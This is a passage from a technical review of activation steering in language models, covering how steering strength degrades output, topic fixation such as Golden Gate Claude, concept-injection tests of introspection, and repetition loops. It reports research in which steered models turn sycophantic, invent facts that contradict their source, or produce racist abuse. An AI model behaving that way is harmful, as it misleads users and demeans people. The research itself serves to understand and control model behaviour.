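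Common words like "to" are likely to gain probability this way. When Park and colleagues moved a model's activation in a straight line from a context that called for "Paris" to one that called for "Berlin", words that fitted both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained probability near the midpoint. At the midpoint, a token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. If "the" has a probability of 0.2 at both ends, and each city has about 0.8 at one end and 0.001 at the other, "the" reaches about 0.78 at the midpoint.

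This side effect comes from moving the activation in a straight line. Park and colleagues propose an alternative, dual steering, which selects the activation whose next-token probabilities differ least from the original ones among all those that express the concept strongly enough. In the taxpayer sentence, it moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Its guarantee depends on a reliable detector for the concept and covers only one prediction at a time.

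### The cost of a small push

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the researchers derive this approximation for a perfectly trained model:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · α²

V is the variance of the gains among the tokens to which the model gives high probability, averaged over all contexts. A vector that raised every likely token's logit by the same amount would not increase the loss. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss curve, where the curve is flat. In the weather example, the loss rises by about 0.005 at α = 0.5 and 0.022 at α = 1, so doubling the strength makes the increase about four and a half times as large. At large α, the loss in this simplified model grows almost linearly.

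The researchers' conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance depends on perfect training. A real model's probabilities differ somewhat from those in its data, which can leave a small term proportional to α, so very weak steering might slightly improve the predictions if the direction happens to be right.

### The limit in a real transformer

Nothing in the simplified model limits the size of the logits. At large α, the token with the highest gain approaches a probability of 1, so even random sampling ends up producing that token alone. A real transformer limits its logits through normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard length. It applies this step before each block inside a layer and once more before the unembedding. A common version is

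LN(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ

where d is the number of entries in the activation, γ is a list of scaling factors that the model learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The researchers use this step to work out what happens at very large α. In the final activation, h + αv + R(α), the last term is the later layers' contribution. Each of those layers reads a normalised copy of the activation, so its input stays within a fixed size however large α becomes. Its output therefore stays within a fixed size as well, and so does the sum R(α). Only αv keeps growing, and eventually the other two terms are negligible beside it. The last normalisation then discards the length of αv and keeps its direction:

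logits → LN(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞, and LN(−v)Wᵀ as α → −∞

The next-token probabilities in the limit don't depend on the prompt, because everything the model computed about it was in h and R(α), which have both dropped out.

A toy example with two-dimensional activations shows the effect, if we ignore R(α). Suppose two prompts give the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. Steering with v = (1, 0) and α = 100 changes them to (103, 4) and (96, 3). Scaled to length 1, both are very nearly (1, 0), so the unembedding receives almost the same input for both prompts. At α = 10, the scaled activations are (0.96, 0.29) and (0.89, 0.45), which are already close.

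If the software adds the vector at every new token, each step of the reply reaches the same limiting next-token probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, then repeats one token forever. Random sampling draws each token from the same probabilities regardless of the earlier text, so the output is a jumble. If the probabilities were 0.4 for "joy", 0.3 for "happy", 0.2 for "laughter" and 0.1 for "smile", a token would match the one before it 30% of the time by chance. Such repeats don't depend on the earlier text, unlike self-reinforcing loops, in which each repeat makes the next more likely.

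The spread of probabilities over the fixed list differs from model to model, because γ and the size of the entries in W limit how far apart the logits can be. If one token has a much higher logit than the rest, sampled text will look like a loop, and if many tokens have similarly high logits, it will look like a word list.

Output visibly breaks down well before the limit. In Louapre's sweep, gibberish began above α = 10, where the added vector was about two-thirds as long as a typical activation at the steered layer. Activations at the last layer are about twice as long, so the vector would have been only about a third of the typical length there. Plenty of information about the prompt remained. The limit therefore describes extreme over-steering, and the breakdown that users see first needs a further explanation.

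### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models range from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others are three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of twelve concepts, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing it. In the main experiments, the model to be steered wrote another 500 passages from an empty prompt, for comparison. The steering vector was again a difference of averages at one layer.

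The researchers list words that were among the ten likeliest next tokens at α = 200 in at least some of the models. The table gives four of these words for each concept.

| Steered concept | Likely next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Apathetic | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
| Depression | discomfort, sadness, despair, uncomfortable |
| Evil | horrifying, destruction, terror, murderous |
| Humorous | comedic, ridiculous, silly, hilarious |
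| Impolite | disrespectful, stupid, rude, insulting |
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Lying | absurd, ridiculous, thieves, truth |
| Optimistic | cheerful, cherish, religious, someday |
| Maths | algebra, geometric, irrational, Pythagorean |
| Coding | robot, automated, widget, software |
| Medical | cardiovascular, neurological, clinical, patients |
| Sycophancy | you, superior, brilliant, impeccable |

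Most of the words clearly relate to the concept. Some describe it, and others are words such a character would use, as when an apathetic person says "whatnot" without discussing apathy. The researchers left out word fragments such as "happ" for readability, so the list looks tidier than the actual output. They also did not rescale the vectors, so α = 200 is a different norm ratio in each model.

As predicted, the probabilities of most tokens rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. The curves kept these shapes when the researchers drew new sets of passages and when they built the vector from only ten passages on each side. But the main plots include only the eight most likely tokens at α = 200. They leave out any token that peaked early and had vanished by then, so they cannot show whether off-target tokens peak first.

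The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. They were generally the ones with the most extreme log-odds when the final layer was steered, as the simplified model requires, but generally not when a middle layer was steered. Steering an early layer produced fewer words related to the concept. A likely reason is that, in the limit, the unembedding acts directly on v. The unembedding was trained on final-layer activations, and an early layer may encode the same concept in a different form. With negative steering at α = −200, none of the plotted tokens was related to the concept.

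To measure how often the concept appeared in longer text, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion contained the concept, counting any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. Most of the curves of concept frequency against strength were S-shaped. In the wider set of tests, the researchers describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Results were less regular for Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying.

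Some of the exceptions were real failures of the simplified model. For certain layers and concepts, the most likely token over a range of steering strengths was a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or a full stop. The output degenerated and the concept became less common. The simplified model cannot produce this result because its probability for the target concept never falls.

Other exceptions came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the concept seemed to appear early, dip, then return. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" in the early outputs as evil. After the researchers gave it examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, most of the early rise disappeared. A dip in a concept curve may therefore have either cause, and the only way to tell which is to read the outputs.

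The loss followed the theory more closely. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. The transformer limit implies this levelling off, because the loss stops changing once the predictions do.

### Where the theory stops

Real contexts mix concepts. A request for business ideas in Paris involves business, travel and possibly the Eiffel Tower, and no single concept determines what should come next. The researchers acknowledge this, and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. For example, a model can be sycophantic by agreeing with a false claim without using any flattering words.

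The theorems describe only a single prediction after a fixed text. In a reply, each chosen token changes the starting probabilities for the next, and small risks at each step add up. If steering gives an unsuitable token a 2% chance at each step, a reply of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The theorems don't show whether the model would then recover or keep producing unsuitable tokens.

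The largest gap in the theory is at intermediate strengths in deep networks, where people usually steer. The exact formulas apply to a model with no layers, and the transformer result applies only as α grows without limit. At intermediate strengths, R(α) changes with the strength and the prompt, and no theorem describes how. The two-step procedure that the researchers suggest therefore relies on measurement. It first finds the strength at which the model clearly degenerates, then searches below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss within a set limit.

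The theorem for concept probability implies that the S-curve stretches differently in each context, but it does not predict how two contexts will compare. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a preprint, tests how far a measurement in ordinary chat carries over to an agent setting, where the model works through a task in several steps with tools. It covers eight combinations of model and steering task on six models, with about 200 test items for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering strength needed for half of the full effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6.

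Pinto also reached strengths at which the S-curve no longer applies. On one task with OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the measured effect in the agent setting was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished at 43 because the output had become incoherent. The curve-fitting software fitted a falling curve to data that had first risen, and placed the half-effect strength at 37, beyond the point of collapse. Pinto excluded this result, and accepts a half-effect strength only if it lies below a measured ceiling, the strength at which the steering vector no longer separates the two settings any better than random vectors of the same length.

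## Fixation on the steered topic

Topic fixation often appears at steering strengths somewhat below those that produce gibberish. The model writes well-formed sentences that keep returning to the steered concept regardless of the prompt. Constant mentions of the concept alone don't meet this definition, because the text may be gibberish or the prompt may be about the concept.

### Testing the definition

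Only prompts unrelated to the steered concept can reveal fixation, and the unsteered model's answers to them are the baseline. If the vector represents the Golden Gate Bridge and a user asks which bridge to visit in San Francisco, recommending the Golden Gate doesn't show that the model is fixated, because it would probably have given the same answer without steering.

Anthropic reported that Golden Gate Claude, when asked how to spend $10, suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. On its own, this answer is odd but usable. It counts as fixation if the bridge also takes over answers about cooking and tax returns. One short reply therefore cannot establish fixation, but a long reply that keeps leaving its subject to discuss the bridge can.

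If a model claims to be the bridge when asked about its physical form, its answer is grammatical and addresses the question but is false. The claim is part of a fixation if the model's other answers also return to the bridge. It also shows a change in how the model describes itself, which is worth recording separately because a model can mention bridges in every reply without claiming to be one.

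A model that prints only "bridge" does not meet the definition of fixation because its output is not grammatical. It is in a repetition loop, even though a keyword count would rank it above every other case.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of fixation dates from May 2024 and involves Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest contained a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations in text were almost all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on other monuments and similar bridges. The feature also responded to images of the bridge and to descriptions of it in other languages, although the SAE was trained only on text.

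The researchers then clamped the feature at 10 times its highest observed value. *Reading*, Silva's summary of the paper, quotes the unsteered model's answer to "What is your physical form?", in which it said it had none and was an artificial intelligence. With the feature clamped, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The clamping multiple varied widely between the paper's experiments.

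| Clamped feature | Multiple of highest observed value | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" a well-known saying |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself |

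Later the same week, Anthropic put a version with a strengthened bridge feature online for 24 hours. Anthropic did not say in its announcement by what multiple it had strengthened the feature, so it may not have been the 10 used in the paper's example. When asked for a love story, this version wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. It would usually describe the bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like.

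Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* records two answers that show different degrees of fixation. Asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". This answered the request but described the bird falsely. In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the model replaced the pretzels with a bridge, though the sentences were fluent and still had the form of a recipe. It said to pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and added that pedestrians could still walk across.

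Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Willison's examples include a remark by the model on its own fixation. The closest example in the paper comes from the experiment with the hatred feature, where the model called its own output "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot". Templeton and colleagues found the response unnerving and thought it suggested a kind of internal conflict. The feature may instead make abuse of any target more likely, including abuse of the model itself. The few quoted lines are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

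### Why ten times the maximum did not break Claude

In Louapre's Llama model, steering the Eiffel Tower feature at ten times its highest value would have added a vector more than three times as long as a typical activation. The output turned to gibberish at a little over twice the highest value.

One explanation is that the multiples measure different things. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Claude's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of entries in each activation. Anthropic does not publish that number, so readers cannot convert the multiple into a norm ratio. If the bridge feature's highest value were 5% of the typical activation length, ten times that value would give a norm ratio of 0.5, close to the threshold Louapre found. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature's highest value was about 32% of the typical length.

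Each feature may account for a smaller share of the activation in Claude, because many narrow features may divide a concept among them. In the largest SAE, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" strongly activated at least five related features, including ones for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks. The smaller share remains a conjecture without the missing lengths.

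The highest observed value is also an unusual reference point, because it comes from the most extreme example in a sample of text. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary on the paper, the median text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. A typical value can therefore be far below the maximum, and two features with the same maximum can have very different typical values.

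Model size is another possible explanation, since a larger model may tolerate relatively stronger steering, but the evidence is mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compared steered OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, scoring their output on a combination of steering success, coherence and variety. Across 16 pairings of concept and steering method, the smaller model did significantly better in 8 and the larger in 2, with no clear difference in the other 6. The study covers one model family and used the same raw strengths for both sizes, so it does not measure how much steering each model can tolerate. Still, its results make it harder to assume that size alone protected Claude.

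Clamping explains little at this strength. A feature's natural value rarely exceeds its observed maximum, so adding 10 times the maximum would usually leave it between 10 and 11 times the maximum, while clamping holds it at exactly 10 times. Both experiments steered near the middle of the model, so the layer is not an obvious difference. The quality of the two SAEs and the two companies' training methods may have mattered. Selection may also have mattered, because the paper illustrates the setting of 10 with a single example, which does not show how often that setting produced broken text.

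### How one topic takes over a reply

In ordinary text, SAE features switch on and off as the subject changes. On average, fewer than 300 of the millions of features in Claude's SAEs were active on any one token. While an unsteered model writes about melting chocolate, a bridge feature should be inactive or nearly so. Steering removes this link between the feature and the text. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiments, the software added the vector to the newest token at every step until the reply ended, regardless of what the model had written or whether the user had changed the subject.

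Steering raises the logits of words associated with the concept at every step. If a word such as "bridge" does not fit in one sentence, the model may still produce it in the next. Once the word appears in the text, further mentions would be more likely even without steering.

A toy calculation shows the effect of this feedback. Suppose each sentence of a ten-sentence reply has a 10% chance of mentioning the bridge. The expected number of mentions is then 1. If the chance rises to 50% for every sentence after the first mention, the expected number becomes 2.4, but the chance that the reply never mentions the bridge is 35% in both cases. The extra mentions all occur in replies that have already mentioned the bridge, so the same steering strength can give some users a normal answer and others a long discussion of the bridge.

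How much the steering vector and the text already written each contribute to the fixation in a real model is an open question. An experimenter could measure this by removing the vector after the first few sentences. If the reply kept returning to the bridge, the text already written would be sustaining the topic.

### Talking about the bridge and claiming to be it

The same shift in word probabilities could lead a steered model to put a bridge in a recipe or to claim that it is a bridge. Suppose the model starts its answer to a question about its physical form with "I am". A description has to follow, and steering has raised the logits of words about the bridge. The model can then claim to be the bridge without any lasting change in how it represents itself.

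*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that steering alone can make a model report its thoughts correctly. If researchers steer a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and then add "love" because of the steering. The answer is correct, but the model need not have represented anything about its own state before it reached that word.

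The published cases of self-identification fit this simpler explanation. Anthropic and Louapre obtained them with questions about the model's form, appearance or identity, which invite a self-description. The lines Willison quotes from the pretzel recipe mention the bridge repeatedly, but in them the model never says it is a bridge. A model that called itself a bridge during an unrelated task, or planned its actions as if it were one, would be better evidence that its self-description had changed.

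### When an injected concept is too strong

Lindsey's experiments, first published in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), also show fixation in newer Claude models. They use concept injection, which is activation steering applied while a model answers questions about its own internal state, to test whether the model can report the injected concept.

Lindsey built vectors for 50 randomly chosen words with the "Tell me about" prompt that *Steering Awareness* also uses. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at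 the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A reply counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. The successes show that an injected concept can affect a reply before the reply names it, which is the first step that topic fixation requires. Sometimes the model mentioned the concept without reporting the injection. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

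Strengths of 2 and 4 gave the most successes. At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated the output, an effect that Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "poetry" injected, the model ignored the question and described poetry as a living breath, a clear case of topic fixation. With "dust", it reported seeing a faint speck of dust, though it had no visual input. With "vegetables", it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey classes as a loss of identity. At still higher strengths, the output was often garbled.

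These are individual examples, and the strengths multiply each word's own vector, so a strength of 4 does not give the same norm ratio for every word. A control experiment gives broader support. When Lindsey injected concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, the model mentioned the concept more often as the strength rose. At high enough strengths, its replies were incoherent and gave neither a yes nor a no, but this did not happen at a strength of 2.

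A steered model can also report an injection but name the wrong concept. Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on large open models, which could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the reply than correct ones.

### Replies that grow alike

If every reply drifts toward the same topic, replies to different prompts should become more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured this similarity in a study of whether steered text could help train programs that detect harmful or unreliable output. They steered toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support). They built vectors with four methods, added them at every layer of the two OLMo-2 models and tested ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. At each setting,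 the model wrote one reply of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

The researchers measured variety within single replies and across sets of replies. Within a reply, they used a score based on how long the text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. Across a set, they measured how far a compression program could shrink the replies. Such a program stores a repeated phrase once and refers back to it, so it can shrink 100 replies with the same closing sentence much further than 100 unrelated ones.

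Variety across replies fell strongly as steering strength increased in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and concept, with the strongest Pearson correlation at −0.93. On this scale, −1 is a perfect straight-line fall and 1 is a perfect straight-line rise. The exception was sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model, where variety rose with steering strength, with a correlation of 0.73. Variety within single replies fell in every combination except toxicity in the larger model, but the correlations for toxicity and unfaithfulness were near zero.

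For these two concepts, the vocabulary within each reply stayed about as varied, but the replies became more alike. Fixation would be expected to produce this pattern, whereas widespread loops would also have reduced the variety within replies. However, the steered concepts are behaviours rather than subjects like a bridge. Sycophantic replies may resemble one another because they all open with the same praise, even if they then discuss different things. Fixation could therefore explain the loss of variety, but the study does not measure fixation itself.

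Each correlation for variety across replies is also based on only ten strengths per steering method. The compression measure is sensitive to reply length, and as strength increased, replies got longer in the larger model and mostly shorter in the smaller one. The researchers cut the replies to a common length to reduce this bias, but acknowledge that some of it remains.

The loss of variety may make steered text less useful as training data. Deshpande and colleagues trained 112 detectors on steered examples from the smaller model, and only 29 outperformed detectors trained on examples obtained by prompting. Text that expressed the concept more strongly was not reliably better training data. Steering success and coherence predicted detector performance more consistently when combined with a measure of variety, although the correlations were moderate, at most 0.49.

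## Repetition loops

A reply fixated on a topic still progresses from one sentence to the next, but a repetition loop can continue until the reply reaches its length limit. Loops caused most of the degradation in Louapre's Eiffel Tower sweep. Models also loop without steering, so ordinary text generation must be part of the explanation.

### Kinds of loop

The shortest loops repeat one token, like Louapre's strings of "E". The token may be unrelated to the steered concept. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered Llama-3.2-1B toward and away from toxicity while it summarised an article on household energy bills. Steering toward toxicity ended in one repeated swear word, and steering away ended in a long run of "and".

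A phrase loop repeats several words, sometimes with small changes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B with an SAE feature linked to disclaimers such as "I don't have feelings". At one strength, most replies ended up repeating phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of". When they suppressed three features together, an explanation of a car engine turned into "high-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure".

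Longer loops repeat a whole sentence. Other loops repeat a formatting mark, such as a hyphen, a full stop or a line break. In some of the tests in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token over a range of strengths, which could easily make the model repeat that mark several times in a row.

The length of the repeated unit determines which detectors catch the loop. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a common rule that flags a reply if it contains the same word at least six times in a row, at least 21 identical characters in a row, or fewer than 20 characters in total. The rule flags "and" written six times in a row, but it misses a ten-word sentence written five times, because no word directly follows itself. Measuring the share of three-word windows that repeat an earlier one catches both. The five copies of the sentence contain 48 windows,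 38 of which are repeats, so the share is 0.79.

Because of this gap, the rule missed most of the damage on the Qwen disclaimer feature. At a strength of 500, the added vector was about 0.6 times as long as a typical activation in the reply, and the rule flagged none of 96 replies. But the replies' lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number, was less than half that of unsteered replies. Only 12 of the 96 had no repeated five-word sequences and a diversity above 0.60, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered replies. A report of 0% degenerate output can therefore describe text that is mostly repetitive.

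### Why models loop without steering

Language models were known to loop before activation steering existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues showed that choosing the most probable text tends to produce bland, repetitive passages. Sampling at random from the most likely tokens avoided much of this. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable with each repetition.

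*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) examines this effect in whole sentences and calls it self-reinforcement. The more often a sentence had already appeared in the text, the higher the probability the model assigned to another copy. This probability rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, such as those from Wikipedia and books, and levelled off at a high value after a few repeats.

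The paper explains in three steps how a loop forms when a program always picks likely text. First, a sentence the model has just written was probable, so it is a good candidate to be written again. Second, the model uses the earlier text to predict what comes next, which favours copying. Third, after several copies, self-reinforcement keeps the loop going. Steering could affect the first step by making certain words or sentences more probable.

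Later research identified some of the components involved. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model reuse a name correctly, but in repetitive text it makes the next item in the loop more likely. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui found individual neurons whose activations grow as a repetition continues. An induction head can copy only a sequence already in the text, so something else has to produce the first repeat.

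### Two ways steering can cause a loop

Steering might cause repetition directly, by making one token the most likely next token regardless of the preceding text. This must happen at extreme strengths, where the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. At lower strengths, steering might only make a first repetition likely, after which each repetition makes another more likely.

An invented example shows how the two routes differ. Suppose that without steering, the token "E" has log-odds of −9, a probability of about 1 in 8,000. On the direct route, steering adds 12, which raises the log-odds to 3 and gives "E" a 95% chance at every step, including the first. On the self-feeding route, steering adds only 6, but each "E" in an unbroken run adds another 2. The table gives the chance that the next token is "E" on the self-feeding route.

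| Length of the run so far | Steering on | Steering switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With steering on, a reply of 100 tokens will almost certainly contain a stray "E". About one in five of these grows into a run of three, which is hard to escape. If the experimenter switches steering off after two Es, the text recovers, but after seven the loop continues without the vector. On the direct route, the chance of an "E" drops back to 1 in 8,000 as soon as steering stops, however long the run.

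Real models probably combine the direct and self-feeding routes. An unsteered model tends to continue a long loop that is already in its context, so even a loop that the vector produced directly could continue after steering is switched off. Switching steering off therefore tests whether the text can sustain a loop, but the beginning of the reply is better evidence of how the loop started. A loop that the vector produces directly should appear within the first few tokens, while a self-feeding loop should follow a stretch of normal text. The replies that Pham and colleagues read by hand repeated tokens or phrases near the end, which fits the self-feeding route better.

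The switch-off test also may not remove all the effects of steering. Programs usually store what each layer computed for earlier tokens and reuse it for every new one, so after steering stops, the model still reads values that came from steered activations. A cleaner test would give the looped text to the unsteered model as new input and let it continue. The closest published evidence comes from experiments that steer only some of the tokens.

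### Loops in steered summaries

Braun and colleagues made the broadest measurements of repetition under steering. They steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means steering vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and tested strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts per setting.

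As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steered property, such as good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, they began to repeat words, usually ones associated with the steering direction. Repetition detectors cannot catch the invented facts. Braun and colleagues had people check 25 news summaries per setting for contradictions of the source. With sentiment steering, Llama 3.2 1B produced 10 contradictions at a strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, compared with 4 without steering. Llama 3.1 8B produced 3 and 4 at the same strengths, compared with 1 without steering.

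The researchers measured repetition by dividing the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words by the total number of pairs. The ten-word sentence repeated five times would score 0.20. The table gives this score for summaries at several steering strengths, along with GPT-5 mini's ratings of the same summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Different word pairs | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
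|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The vector was probably the one for readability, because the judge's ratings of simplicity changed the most over the sweep. The small drop in word variety at a strength of 1 need not mean looping, since simple language uses fewer different words and fluency had hardly changed. But between 1 and 2, variety and fluency both fell sharply. These are averages, so they don't show how many summaries looped.

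In Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity steering damaged the summaries at strengths above 1, while sentiment steering left their similarity to human-written references almost unchanged up to 1.5. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. They argue that it makes toxic text so unlikely that the vector has to be very strong, and the model then loops on swear words instead of writing a coherent toxic summary. When they added an instruction to use toxic language, moderate steering produced toxic summaries without a complete breakdown. This supports their explanation by showing that toxic content alone doesn't cause the loops.

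The researchers did not rescale the vectors, so a longer toxicity vector could also have contributed. Differences in norm ratio may partly explain their finding that larger models resist damage better.

### Collapse by behaviour and direction

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Contrastive activation addition is the difference-of-averages method that Raj used. The paper divides degenerate output into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, in which the text breaks off, and sets a numerical criterion for each.

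Across seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment, the study found conditions under which output collapsed abruptly. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and for a given behaviour, the risk differed between adding the vector and subtracting it. The researchers conclude that collapse depends on the combination of behaviour and direction as well as on strength. Izawa and colleagues also found that risk differed by direction, but in their tests of six personas, adding the vector was always riskier.

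The toy calculation suggests why collapse could be abrupt. On the self-feeding route, a small increase in steering strength can raise the chance of a second repeat enough that most runs keep repeating. The calculation also suggests why steering direction could matter, since adding and subtracting a vector favour different tokens, and some tokens are easier to repeat than others. For example, "and" can follow almost anything, while a rare word fits in few places. The study's results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

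The workshop study also found that steering only the early tokens of a reply reduced collapse while preserving the intended effect. This suggests that many loops need continued steering, at least until they are established, because stopping early would not help much if a few steered tokens were usually enough to start a self-feeding loop. The result does not rule out self-feeding loops, since steering may have stopped before the first repetition.

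### Steering only some of the tokens

Steering can also be applied to a random subset of tokens instead of the early ones. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) added the steering vector before each token with probability p and otherwise left the activation unchanged. It used SAE directions to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B.

In Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. In the Gemma toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. The strength was set just below the point where quality fell sharply under full steering, so these results describe moderate damage, not full collapse. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell,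 so getting the full effect may mean losing some of the gain in quality.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the opening of a reply, and their results qualify the workshop study's advice. In Gemma, they steered the first 32 tokens in about 90% of replies, or 27% of all generated tokens. This lowered the toxicity score by 0.230, nearly as much as the 0.263 from steering a random 87% of tokens. But it raised the probability of fear by only 0.070, compared with 0.251 for random steering. A polite opening may be enough to keep a reply polite, but fear may need repeated steering as the text goes on.

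A follow-up selects the tokens by what the model is already doing. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measure how far each activation points along the steering direction and call this its alignment. One method steers only tokens whose alignment falls below a threshold. The other also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls and steers each token with probability

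pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here eₜ is how far the current token's alignment falls short of a target, ēₜ is the running average of that shortfall, and κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly each affects the probability. The researchers adjust p₀ until the method steers the desired share of tokens.

These methods were compared on Gemma-2-2B, with the same vector at the same strength. The model followed general instructions while being steered to reduce toxicity. The table gives the share of three-token windows that were repeated.

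| How the software chooses tokens | 20% steered | 50% steered | 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Low alignment now | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Low alignment now and recently | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Unsteered text scored 0.01 for repetition, and text with every token steered scored 0.09. With 80% of tokens steered, choosing them at random was no better than steering every token, while the running-average method kept repetition close to the unsteered level. The two selective methods also changed toxicity and emotion more than random choice did when the same share of tokens was steered, so their fluency did not come from weaker steering.

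These results are a rough test of the two routes. If a loop needed the vector at every step, unsteered tokens should interrupt it. With 80% of tokens steered at random, the chance of ten steered tokens in a row is only about one in nine, yet repetition was as high as with full steering. Some repetition evidently continues through unsteered tokens. Stored values from earlier steered tokens could explain this as well as self-reinforcement could. A score of 0.09 is also too low to represent constant looping.

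The self-feeding route could also explain why the selective methods do better. They skip tokens that are already well aligned, which often come after the steered concept has appeared in the text. That earlier mention already makes another one more likely, and adding the vector would increase the risk further. Braun and colleagues tried a similar rule, skipping any token that was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. The summaries were less damaged, but steering had less effect. They tested the rule at a strength of 1, where summaries were usually still fluent, so it is unknown whether it prevents severe loops.

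### What a repetition penalty does

The usual repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared, dividing it by a constant θ if it is positive and multiplying it by θ if it is negative. With θ = 1.1, a token with a logit of 20 drops to 18.2. The penalty is the same whether the token has appeared once or fifty times.

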